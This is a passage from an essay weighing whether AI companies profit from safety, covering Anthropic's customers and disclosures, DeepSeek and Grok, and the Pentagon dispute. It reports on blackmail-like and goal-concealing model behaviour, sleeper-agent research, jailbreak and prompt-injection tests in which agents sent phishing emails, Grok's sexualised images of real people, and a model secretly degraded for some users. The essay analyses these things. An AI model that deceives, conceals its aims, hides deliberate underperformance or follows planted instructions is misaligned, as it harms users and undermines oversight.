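The founders' control of Anthropic also makes it harder to tell how much reputation contributes to the company's decision to fund alignment research. If they would fund it anyway, praise for the research changes little there. Praise may matter more at a rival whose leaders need a business reason to fund such work.

Investors don't seem to supply that reason. Anthropic told them in the draft prospectus that the returns on its safety investments were unclear, and that safety research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled people. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that the final filing plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A prospectus is a cautious legal document and not the best guide to what a company will do,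 but it is where Anthropic would advertise hidden safety work if it thought that would attract shareholders.

Publication probably matters most for hiring, but employees can also damage a company's name. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". A record of good papers evidently doesn't satisfy everyone who has worked at the company.

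### The price of candour

Publishing bad news can damage the reputation a company hoped to earn. In the blackmail experiments, models from several companies behaved similarly, but Anthropic had tested Claude first and many headlines were about Claude. Anthropic later had to warn investors in its prospectus about behaviour "resembling blackmail". Its figures on compute got a similar reception. Ghaffary presented them as showing how Anthropic divides its resources between speeding up AI and making it safe, a comparison the company would have avoided by publishing nothing.

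The disclosures are more believable because they are costly signals, which a company that cared only about appearances would have less reason to send. But the signal is weaker if alarming results also help the company. Some readers take a story about a scheming model as proof that the model is clever, so a company that sells both clever models and protection against them can benefit whether readers are impressed or alarmed.

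Competitors can also become more candid by agreeing to examine each other's work. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, and both published their findings in August. Anthropic judged OpenAI's o3 to be at least as well aligned as its own models in simulated tests, but found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 too willing to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models answered more questions but got more wrong.

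The exercise found faults in both companies' models, which makes it more convincing than a company's report on itself. It also gave each company a reason to fix faults that a rival had already described in public. But behavioural tests can't rule out that a model recognised it was being tested. Checking for this would have meant looking inside the models, so each company would have had to reveal its most valuable secrets to a direct competitor.

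## Whether customers choose Claude for its safety

Anthropic tells the businesses that pay for Claude that its safety work is a reason to choose its models, though few of them will read an alignment paper. Jack Clark's bet that safer technology earns more depends on whether safety matters to these customers when they choose a model.

### What Anthropic promises businesses

*Your partner in safer, more responsible AI*, an Anthropic sales leaflet probably from late 2024, promises business customers "fewer PR crises, less downtime, and lower chances of regulatory fines" and describes the company's research on deceptive models and jailbreaks. Buyers can check some of these claims far more easily than others.

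| What Anthropic offers | Whether a buyer can check it |
|---|---|
| Less downtime | Yes, within weeks |
| Fewer invented answers and less abusive language | Mostly, through testing and customers' complaints |
| Better resistance to jailbreaks | Partly, through known attacks and outside rankings |
| Fewer public embarrassments and fines | Hardly, since the buyer never sees what another model would have done |
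| Research on models that hide their aims | No |

Anthropic describes the danger in the last row in business terms. A model with a hidden trigger might leak a customer's data, and a deceptive one might withhold information from managers. These are sensible worries, but Anthropic overstates the evidence. It writes that developers can create such triggers "inadvertently", but Hubinger's team built its deceptive models on purpose. Anthropic also claims that its training method makes models "inherently aligned with human and business values", though it warns in the same leaflet that advanced AI might hide its intentions.

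One of Anthropic's three customer examples is GitLab, which makes tools for software developers. GitLab said that Claude stood out in its tests for avoiding unsafe or deceptive behaviour and for writing accurate code. Another is the delivery company DoorDash, which built a customer service system on Claude in eight weeks. Anthropic says that Claude's handling of invented answers, malicious instructions and abusive language helped halve the development time.

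The third customer, the banking software company nCino, comes closest to buying safety for its own sake. One of its first questions to AI providers was about their trust and security policies, and it thought Anthropic was ahead. But its vice president for data and AI said the combination of safety and performance had "blown our minds". Anthropic chose these customers, so they show that such buyers exist but not how common they are.

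### Growth and the warnings to investors

Businesses are buying a great deal of Claude, whatever their reasons. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports, from the October 2026 filing, that revenue reached $16.29 billion in the first half of the year, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. The number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year rose from just over 950 to more than 11,900.

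Most of Anthropic's revenue growth seems to have come from existing customers. According to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, a group of customers who spent $100 a year earlier would now be spending about $900. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that total revenue grew faster, from $2.5 billion in the first nine months of 2025 to $33.2 billion in the same months of 2026, or about $1,330 for every $100 a year earlier. If the two figures cover comparable customers and periods, existing customers supplied roughly two-thirds of the increase.

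A reputation for safety should matter most when a company first chooses a supplier. A customer that increases its spending ninefold has probably found the product useful, although a year without trouble may also persuade it to give Claude more sensitive work.

Anthropic also emphasises customers' experience of its models when it describes its sales. It calls its pricing "pay-for-intelligence" because customers pay according to how much they use the models. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes the company's description of individual users as a "powerful top-of-funnel engine", meaning that people try Claude privately and then press for it at work.

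The New Republic also reports that two business customers, widely believed to be SpaceX and Microsoft, provide about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue. SpaceX owns xAI, which received a D in the latest AI Safety Index. If SpaceX is one of the two, it is unlikely to have chosen Claude out of concern about catastrophic risks.

Anthropic has warned investors that failing to manage safety risks could hurt its brand and financial results, NDTV Profit reports. Many of its customers have no long-term contract and can stop spending at any time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*. Because these customers can leave so easily, Anthropic has more to lose if outsiders find that it is doing too little on safety.

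Companies list every danger they can think of in a prospectus, and Anthropic's list runs to more than 90 pages. Its warning about losing customers does not estimate how many would leave. Taking a strict position can also reduce sales. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic says its dispute with the Pentagon could cause "significant reputational harm" however the courts rule. Customers might delay purchases, forgo them or demand extra protection in their contracts.

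Two other warnings matter more for the race to the top. Anthropic told investors that the rest of the industry might not adopt similar safety measures, in effect admitting that the race might fail. It also said that its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". Anthropic would then be less able to judge its models' aims for customers who rely on it because they can't judge them themselves.

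### Coding, price and the cloud

Claude's skill at writing code is a simpler explanation for much of Anthropic's success. In mid-2025 Mint described Claude 4 as a hit with fast-growing coding companies such as Cursor, and Anthropic hoped programmers would introduce it to the rest of their firms. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credits Anthropic's lead largely to its early focus on business customers.

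Concern about safety may have led Anthropic to focus on products for work. According to Mint, the company chose this focus early on rather than build entertainment or leisure products, because those might be addictive. If so, the founders' concern led them into a very profitable market, but customers didn't have to share that concern, and a rival could choose the same market without sharing it either.

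Customers probably don't choose Claude mainly for its price. *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, a Stratechery essay by the technology analyst Ben Thompson, cites an estimate that a $200 subscription buys $8,000 worth of Claude but $14,000 worth of OpenAI's coding tool, Codex.

Availability through cloud companies is probably more important, because a business that already rents computers from Amazon can add Claude without taking on a new supplier. DoorDash used Claude through Amazon. Anthropic warned investors that the big cloud companies also have their own models and could favour them in pricing or placement. This would be less of a risk to Anthropic if its customers insisted on the safest model.

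The third quarter of 2026 provides a rough test. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that revenue rose 47% from the previous quarter to $16.96 billion. That implies revenue of about $11.5 billion in the second quarter, up around 140% from $4.8 billion in the first, so growth had slowed.

Mowshowitz links the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models were weaker relative to those of OpenAI and others. He also mentions problems with how long Anthropic keeps customers' data, and claims that demand dips in the summer. The slowdown fits the idea that customers follow the best model. But no company could have sustained the earlier pace for long, and growth of 47% in three months gives little reason to think customers were leaving in large numbers.

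### Asking the buyers

In autumn 2024, Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm with a large investment in Anthropic, surveyed 600 people who make technology decisions at American companies. The most common reason they gave for moving to a new model was security and safety (46%), followed by price (44%), performance (42%) and new capabilities (41%).

The order means little, because with 600 people chance alone can shift a percentage by about four points either way. "Security and safety" is also a broad answer. A manager worried about leaked customer records would choose it as readily as one worried about a model's concealed aims. Menlo itself linked Claude's gains that year to companies switching from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet when the new model took the lead.

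Investors' figures can be repeated without being identified as theirs. inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude* cites "independent enterprise survey data" for its claim that Claude has 42% to 54% of companies' AI coding work, compared with about 21% for OpenAI. Menlo, an Anthropic investor, published the same percentages in two reports in 2025. The site also claims that Claude has become the default choice of banks, law firms and hospitals because they check a supplier's governance before buying. That fits nCino's account, but it is an investment site's assertion, not a survey result.

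Experiments can get closer to what people would pay. *Consumers are willing to pay a price for explainable, but not for green AI* (König, Wurster and Siewert, 2022) describes an experiment in which more than 1,000 people in Germany chose between imaginary AI assistants that differed in price and other features. Researchers can use many such choices to estimate how much each feature is worth to buyers. People valued an assistant that could explain itself, but a small extra cost was enough to cancel the benefit.

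An assistant that explains itself isn't necessarily safe, and consumers choosing between hypothetical products may behave differently from a bank's purchasing department. But an explanation helps the person who pays for it, and people would probably pay even less for protection that mostly benefits strangers.

### Claude without advertisements

Anthropic's best-known appeal to consumers was about advertising rather than safety. In February 2026, shortly after OpenAI announced that it would test ads in ChatGPT, Anthropic ran commercials around the Super Bowl. In one of them, a man asks how to communicate better with his mother, and the woman playing the chatbot starts promoting a dating site for meeting older women. The slogan was "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." Altman called the campaign dishonest because OpenAI had said that ads would be separate from ChatGPT's answers and would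 not influence them.

The commercials promoted the kind of trust people place in an adviser who works for them. Safety from catastrophe is different, because a model could serve its user faithfully while helping him build a weapon to use against other people. Consumers can also detect advertisements in a chatbot more easily than a concealed aim, although a secret bias in its answers would be nearly as hard to detect as that aim.

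Anthropic could make this promise at little cost because it earned most of its money from businesses. OpenAI, which had far more users who paid nothing, went ahead with its test. The promise helped Anthropic's brand stand out because OpenAI had a strong financial reason not to copy it, but a promise that rivals don't copy does nothing for a race to the top.

Being seen as trustworthy may still help a company be seen as safe. Someone who likes how Claude treats them may assume that Anthropic is careful about weapons too, and may then recommend Claude at work. Downloads rose after Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which suggests that some consumers reward a principled stand even when it has little to do with how they use the product.

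The two reputations can also conflict. When Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model in June 2026, it began keeping data from all use of the model for 30 days, even for business customers whose data it had promised not to keep. Anthropic said it needed the records to prevent jailbreaks. A customer who cared about privacy could reasonably trust the company less because of a measure intended to make its models safer.

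### Thompson's argument about the safety mission

Thompson thinks the data policy is part of a pattern. He argues that Anthropic's leaders sincerely believe they alone take the dangers of superintelligence seriously enough, and that this belief lets them justify aggressive business decisions. Records of how customers use Fable would be very valuable for training new models. Anthropic said it would not train on them, but Thompson points out that it set up no safeguard, such as third-party storage, to guarantee this.

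His strongest example concerns customers who use Claude to develop AI. Anthropic disclosed in Fable's system card that it would make the model less effective at helping build frontier language models, without telling users when this happened. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Its stated reason was that other developers might build equally dangerous systems without equivalent safeguards, but the measure would also have hindered its competitors. After controversy, Anthropic began routing these requests to an older model and telling users when it did so.

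The original policy should worry customers whatever Anthropic's motive was. They can't easily distinguish a model performing at full capability from one whose performance is deliberately limited, so the policy gave Anthropic's product a new credence quality, meaning one that buyers can't readily verify even after use. To its credit, Anthropic published the policy, which allowed critics to learn of it and object.

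Policy changes that follow from Anthropic's mission do not always help its business, though Thompson writes that every one "happens to be great for business". President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms. The company also delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express's report on the October prospectus. Even the data policy may have reduced its sales, if Mowshowitz is right about the third quarter.

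If Thompson replied that people with a mission will accept losses for it as well as profits, almost any decision would fit his theory. His predictions are more useful because they could turn out wrong. He suspects that Anthropic will train on the stored data unless many customers leave. He also expects it to sell more of its own finished products while restricting other companies' direct access to its models, and to give safety as the reason.

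If that happens, outsiders can ask whether a less profitable measure would have protected people just as well. The secret limits on Fable do badly by this standard, because Anthropic soon found a way to restrict the same requests openly. Shareholders can now test a promise Amodei made on the day Anthropic's shares began trading. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that he promised to take "as long as is necessary" to train and release models, and not to bend to business pressure.

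### A reason to buy, a requirement or a by-product

Customers who want safety might pay extra for it, or they might require a minimum level of safety and then choose for other reasons. Others may buy the best model and get some safety along with it.

There is little sign that many customers pay extra for Claude because of its safety. None of the three customers in Anthropic's leaflet describes accepting a worse or more expensive model because it was safer. Menlo's survey comes closest to showing such a choice, but its respondents did not have to give anything up for safety.

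A minimum safety requirement fits nCino's account better and affects competition differently. Suppose a bank rejects any supplier that scores below 70 out of 100 in its safety review, and that Anthropic scores 90, OpenAI 75 and xAI 50. Anthropic gains nothing over OpenAI from its extra 15 points, while xAI must improve or lose the contract. Such requirements raise the minimum level of safety, which is Adler's concern, but give the highest-scoring company no reason to improve further. A bank that reviews policies and certificates also won't reward a company for checking its models for concealed aims.

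The by-product explanation probably accounts for a large part of Claude's sales. More capable models tend to make fewer mistakes, and Ren and colleagues found that they also score higher on many safety tests. Thompson also suggests that Anthropic's mission attracts talented researchers, many of them from OpenAI. If these researchers build a better model, Anthropic's concern for safety helps sell Claude even to customers who have never thought about safety.

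Sales figures can't distinguish between these explanations, because a reliable model and a safe one look the same to a customer until something goes badly wrong. Researchers could learn more by running an experiment like the German one and asking business buyers to choose between models that write equally good code but differ in price and in whether outside experts have searched them for concealed aims.

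## Commercial success of models with few safeguards

If customers mostly buy the best model and get some safety along with it, a company might save money by leaving the safeguards out. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and maker of the chatbot Grok, have come close to trying this. Both released capable models with weak safeguards and attracted millions of users. If the weak safeguards didn't hurt their business, their rivals have little commercial reason to copy Anthropic.

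### DeepSeek's rise

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on many mathematics and coding tests. DeepSeek charged developers $2.19 per million tokens (word fragments) of output, while OpenAI charged $60. Within a week, DeepSeek's chatbot was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store.

On 31 January, researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania published a safety test of six models. They used an automated jailbreak with 50 harmful requests picked at random from a public collection, and R1 answered all 50. Weak defences were normal at the time. The attack worked 96% of the time on Meta's Llama 3.1 and 86% of the time on GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, the market leader. It worked less than half the time on only two models, OpenAI's o1-preview (26%) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (36%).

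The American government ran a larger test that year. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares three DeepSeek models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. When the testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, and the American models responded to 8%. The testers also built agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, and planted malicious instructions for them to encounter. Agents running on DeepSeek's model were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as those running on the American models. In the simulation, some sent phishing emails or stole passwords.

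The gap is too large to dismiss and fits the Cisco result, although NIST, a US standards agency, isn't a neutral judge of Chinese competitors. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, used the announcement to declare that "American AI dominates". The two tests suggest that the leading American companies improved their defences a great deal during 2025 while DeepSeek hardly did. The tests used different attacks, so the comparison is rough.

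Developers kept downloading DeepSeek's models despite their few safeguards. NIST found that downloads from model-sharing sites had grown by nearly 1,000% since January 2025. It also found that one American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance, so by that measure DeepSeek's price advantage had shrunk or disappeared by then.

DeepSeek has stayed competitive but has not regained the excitement of its first weeks. By August 2025, ByteDance's Doubao had overtaken it as China's most used chatbot, according to the research firm QuestMobile. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) puts that model, released in spring 2026, about eight months behind the frontier. Neither setback was obviously connected to safeguards.

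Several governments restricted DeepSeek, mostly because of where its users' data went, and a better defence against jailbreaks would not have satisfied any of them. Italy's privacy regulator blocked the app in January 2025, South Korea suspended new downloads for about two months, and Australia and Taiwan banned it from government devices.

DeepSeek can restrict a model when it has to, and it has put effort into the restrictions that the Chinese government enforces. Its chatbot refuses to discuss many subjects that the government considers sensitive, and Chinese law requires such controls. NIST found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did. Some of that may come from the training data, but the refusals look deliberate.

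### Models that anyone can download

DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so anyone with enough computing power can run the models without DeepSeek's involvement. These users don't get the classifiers, account checks and monitoring that a company operates on its own servers. The refusals a model learned in training do come with the weights, but users can weaken them by retraining the model. DeepSeek can't see this happen, cut off the user's access or recall the copy.

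A company can still publish weights carefully. In August 2025, OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss, one of the American models in NIST's comparison. Before the release, OpenAI trained a copy to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and concluded that even this version stayed below its "high" risk level. Such testing is the main precaution available, because safeguards added after the release don't affect copies that people already have.

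Open-weight models' share of use depends on which users are counted. OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of models, studied its own traffic with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. By late 2025, open-weight models handled about a third of that traffic, and Chinese open-weight models had averaged about 13% over the previous year. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated that open-weight models accounted for only 11% of large companies' language model use in 2025, down from 19% in 2024. Neither figure covers all use, and OpenRouter's customers are unusually willing to switch models.

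Buyers can have good reasons to choose these models even if they don't want fewer safeguards. Many cloud companies can offer the same open model, which pushes the price down. A hospital or bank can run it on its own machines without sending patient or client records to the developer. No supplier can withdraw the model or change it without notice. Anthropic's data policy for Fable and its secret limits on that model gave businesses two more reasons to want this control.

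Some users want fewer restrictions. OpenRouter's study found that role-play made up about half of all use of open-weight models, and suggested that looser content filters were part of the attraction. Most role-play is harmless, and a story with sex or violence is far less dangerous than help with a weapon. But a developer that weakens its filters to please these users may also weaken them for everyone else.

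### Grok's first scandal and its defence contract

xAI has made the lack of restrictions a selling point. On 8 July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages on Musk's social network X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised four days later and blamed a change to Grok's instructions, which had encouraged it to be blunt and not to fear offending people.

The day after those posts, xAI launched Grok 4 without a system card, the usual report on a model's tests and risks. Safety researchers at rival companies criticised this publicly, including Boaz Barak of OpenAI and Samuel Marks of Anthropic, who called it reckless. xAI published a short report in August. The episode slightly supports the idea of a race to the top, since xAI adopted its competitors' practice after their employees embarrassed it, but the report came six weeks after the launch, too late to affect the decision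 to release the model.

On 14 July, six days after the Hitler posts, the US Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million. It also gave contracts with the same ceiling to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, so it didn't choose xAI over the more careful companies. The department had presumably been negotiating for some time, but it didn't exclude xAI over the scandal.

### The images of real people

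That summer, xAI added a "Spicy" mode to its image and video generator that allowed sexual content. Around the turn of 2026, X users discovered that they could post a photograph of a real person and have Grok undress them. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* (2026) describes a study by the non-profit AI Forensics of 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok in the week from Christmas Day. The study found that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire". Of these people, 81% appeared to be women and 2% to be 18 or younger, as judged by Google's Gemini model.

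The reporters Satter, Wang and Dastin cite another group's estimate that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in all. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, puts the number showing children at 23,000 or more. That figure is extrapolated from a sample, so it could be too high or too low. Musk said he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors made by Grok, but his claim covers only nudity, and most of the images at issue showed people in underwear or bikinis.

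xAI had very few people working on the problem. According to internal documents that Vergnolle cites from the *Washington Post*, the team responsible for preventing major harms had two or three members for most of 2025. X had also sent the EU three annual reports on the risks of its service, and none of them assessed Grok. One rated the spread of child abuse material on X as a "low risk item".

### What the scandals did to the business

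Grok belongs to SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026 and then went public, so its finances are unusually open. SpaceX's *S-1/A* (2026) reports that the business containing both Grok and X had revenue of $3.2 billion and an operating loss of $6.4 billion in 2025. Revenue was $818 million in the first quarter of 2026, at the height of the image scandal, compared with a quarterly average of $800 million in 2025, so the scandal had no visible effect on revenue.

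It didn't bring a surge in revenue either. Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) notes that $818 million was about a third less than Twitter alone used to earn in a quarter. Advertisers had been leaving X since Musk bought the company in 2022, partly because of what appeared next to their ads. This is probably the clearest case of a company losing customers over weak safeguards, but it concerns human posts more than Grok's.

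Grok had a large audience that mostly didn't pay. SpaceX counted about 117 million monthly users of Grok's features in March 2026, two months after the scandal. A marketing firm estimated 83.5 million for the last quarter of 2025, but it probably used a different method, so the apparent growth is doubtful. Social Media Today reports 1.9 million subscribers to Grok's own paid plans. Another 4.4 million people paid for X's premium plans, which include Grok among other benefits.

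Revenue then rose sharply, mainly from renting out computing power rather than from Grok. It reached $2.56 billion in the second quarter, and SiliconANGLE attributes $1.6 billion of that to new computing rental contracts. The other roughly $960 million was about 30% more than the whole business's revenue a year earlier. In the third quarter, revenue reached $7.56 billion, according to Financial Express' *SpaceX's AI boom pays off* (2026), again largely from computing power.

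The biggest known tenant is Anthropic, the company best known for safety, which agreed in May to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month. At the full rate, that is $3.75 billion a quarter, or about half of the AI business's third-quarter revenue. Khaleej Times' *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* (2026) describes a business closer to a cloud provider than an AI developer, with Grok overshadowed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. SpaceX's success in AI is therefore poor evidence that a chatbot with few safeguards makes money.

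### Slow penalties

The authorities reacted quickly to the images but have been slow to punish anyone for them.

| Authority | What it did | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia and Malaysia | Blocked Grok in January 2026 | Both restored access within about three weeks, after promises of better safeguards |
| Ofcom, the British regulator | Opened an investigation of X on 12 January | Still open in October; Ofcom narrowed it to illegal content |
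| European Commission | Began investigating Grok's role on X in January | No decision by 3 December |
| French prosecutors | Summoned Musk for questioning in April | Musk did not appear |

The Commission had fined X €120 million in December 2025, but Boston 25 News' *EU vows to defend its stand against X* reports that the fine was for misleading users with its blue checkmarks. X is challenging the fine in court with the support of the US Justice Department. American pressure may be one reason European regulators are proceeding carefully with Grok.

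Lawsuits have been more expensive so far. *SpaceX Listed Grok's ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* reports that SpaceX had set aside $530 million for possible legal losses by December 2025, partly because of complaints about sexualised images. By August 2026, it had $354 million set aside for probable losses, according to MLex's *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses* (2026). *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP* (Swift, 2026) lists privacy and patent cases alongside those over Grok's images, so only part of the money relates to weak safeguards.

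SpaceX has also told investors that the investigations could restrict its access to some markets, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *SpaceX Warns Probes Into xAI Could Limit Market Access*. Gizmodo quotes the company's warning that Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes might produce exploitative images or misinformation, so SpaceX evidently knew of the risk and thought the modes were worth keeping.

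The size of a fine and the chance of having to pay it do more than delay to explain why the threat has so little force. At a discount rate of 10%, a $1 billion fine that a company is certain to pay in two years still costs it the equivalent of $826 million today. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) gives the maximum fine as £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. If Ofcom counted everything that Grok and X earned in 2025, the maximum would be about $320 million, which is what SpaceX's AI business spent on buildings and equipment every four days in early 2026.

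### Why people use these models anyway

The success of DeepSeek and Grok has three plausible explanations. Users may want fewer restrictions, they may care about price and ability and ignore safety, or weak safeguards may not have hurt the companies yet. Much of the evidence fits all three explanations, but some of it helps distinguish between them.

Price and ability best explain DeepSeek's popularity in its first weeks. The chatbot was free and could reason about as well as one OpenAI charged for. The app reached the top of the charts before Cisco published its test, so few users are likely to have known how weak the safeguards were. It also wouldn't discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, which made it an unlikely choice for people who disliked restrictions.

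Other companies offered free image generators that were at least as good as Grok's, but those generally refused to undress strangers in pictures. People who went to Grok for such pictures chose it because it lacked that restriction. They made a great many images, but the images don't seem to have brought in much money, and the people pictured bore most of the harm.

The best evidence that penalties matter is where xAI applied its new restrictions. In January it first limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. A few days later, X said Grok would stop undressing real people in places where this is illegal, according to IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026). Satter and colleagues also mention a more general block on requests for sexualised images of real people. Varying restrictions by country makes sense for a company worried about prosecution,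 but one worried about its reputation with customers would have little reason to do it.

X also responded to regulators in a smaller matter. Ofcom found that some accounts could get past X's age checks and see pornography, and X fixed this as soon as Ofcom raised it. Like X, DeepSeek adds restrictions when a government that can hurt it demands them, as its political refusals show. This suggests that weak safeguards are mostly a choice rather than a lack of skill.

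### Do such companies lose careful customers?

Defenders of the race to the top can reply that these companies lose business in a way that is harder to see, because banks, hospitals and governments won't buy from them. They can add that the companies will sooner or later need safeguards to win those customers.

The Defense Department's adoption of Grok is the hardest case for this reply to explain, because few customers have more to lose from an unreliable model. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 12 January 2026, the day Ofcom opened its investigation, that Grok would run on the Pentagon's networks. But the department isn't a typical buyer, and Musk's political connections may have mattered more than anything in a safety review.

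Large companies' purchases give more support to the reply that careful buyers avoid models with few safeguards. Open-weight models have a smaller share in Menlo's estimate of enterprise use than on OpenRouter, as one would expect if careful buyers avoided them, though big companies also like having a supplier to call when something breaks. Grok's weak sales to businesses are also consistent with the reply. But neither pattern shows that buyers avoided these models because of their safeguards, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also had stronger models.

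Both companies have taken small steps on safety. xAI published a safety framework and a report on Grok 4, and it restricted the images. In September 2025, the same month NIST reported the 94% failure rate, DeepSeek published safety tests of R1 in the journal *Nature* and described filters that protect its own chatbot service. Those filters may well work, but they don't protect a business that runs the downloaded model.

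The EU's new ban on AI tools that undress people, which took effect in the first week of December 2026, may do more. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another law when it had not yet enforced the existing one. Her argument is persuasive in X's case, but a specific ban leaves a company less room to argue that its chatbot wasn't covered.

### How many customers must care

A simple example shows what share of the market has to care about safety. Suppose five companies sell equally good models in a market worth 100. Some customers insist on a supplier with strong safeguards, 5% prefer one with weak safeguards, and the rest have no preference and split equally among the five companies. Safeguards cost each company 2, which is a tenth of its revenue if it has a fifth of the market.

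At first no company has safeguards, and each earns 20. The first company to adopt them wins all the customers who insist on safety. If these customers are 3.75% of the market, the company earns 3.75 from them and 18.25 from a fifth of the indifferent 91.25%. That totals 22, and the safeguards cost 2, so the company earns 20, the same as before. If a larger share of customers insists on safety, the company earns more by adopting safeguards.

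Now suppose four companies have adopted safeguards and the fifth is deciding. If it joins them, it earns 20 and pays 2, which leaves 18. If it holds out, it gets all of the 5% who dislike restrictions, because it is the only company without safeguards, and a fifth of the indifferent customers. When 30% of the market insists on safety, the indifferent customers make up 65%, so the holdout also earns 5 + 13 = 18, and it joins only if more than 30% insist.

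For n companies, the share q that would persuade the last one is

q > (n − 1)u + c − f

where u is the share of customers who prefer weak safeguards, c is the cost of safeguards and f is the expected penalty for not having them. Both c and f are fractions of the revenue a company earns with an equal share of the market.

The three explanations correspond to a high u, a low q and a low f in this formula. The largest effect comes from u, because the last company without safeguards gets every customer who dislikes restrictions. If no customers disliked them, the threshold in the example would fall from 30% to 10%. Fines can also make safeguards worthwhile when few customers care about them. A fine of 10% of revenue that was certain to be imposed each year would lower the threshold from 30% to 20%, and one above 30% would make safeguards worthwhile even if no customer cared.

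The figures are invented, and real companies don't have equally good models. Nobody has measured q or u, and both must differ between markets. Banks probably have a high q and a u near zero, while people looking for a companion or a crude joke may have a low q and a high u. But the contrast between 3.75% and 30% doesn't depend on the exact numbers. A small group of careful customers can make one safety-minded company rich without giving the last holdout any reason to change. Anthropic can therefore sell well while Grok persists, and neither fact settles whether the race to the top works.

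## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to loosen its safeguards for the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. A customer who dislikes safeguards can usually only buy from another company, but the department could also punish Anthropic. The refusal briefly made Claude the most popular phone app in the United States. It also led to a ban that Anthropic was still fighting in court nine months later.

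### Two exceptions to a military contract

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of the dispute.

Anthropic's rules for the Pentagon were looser than its rules for ordinary customers. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, for example, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could neither see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do nor block prohibited uses, so it relied on the Pentagon to honor these limits.

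In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gave a different reason for each of the two exceptions. He objected to mass surveillance on principle. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He objected to fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human, mainly because he considered current models too unreliable. He thought such weapons might one day be vital to national defence,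 and said the Pentagon had not accepted his offer to work on making them more reliable.

### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. Otherwise Hegseth would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February, pointing out that Hegseth was threatening to treat Anthropic as a danger to national security while also treating Claude as essential to it.

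At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and went further, forbidding anyone who does business with the military to do any business with Anthropic. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Casts Cloud of Doubt Over Anthropic’s AI Business* quotes an expert who thought such a boycott would be "a death blow" to the company.

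The formal designation of 3 March was narrower and covered defence work. The next morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had written the memo justifying the designation, emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and said "we are very close here".

### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had used two laws to exclude Anthropic, so the company sued in two courts on 9 March. They reached opposite results.

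| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
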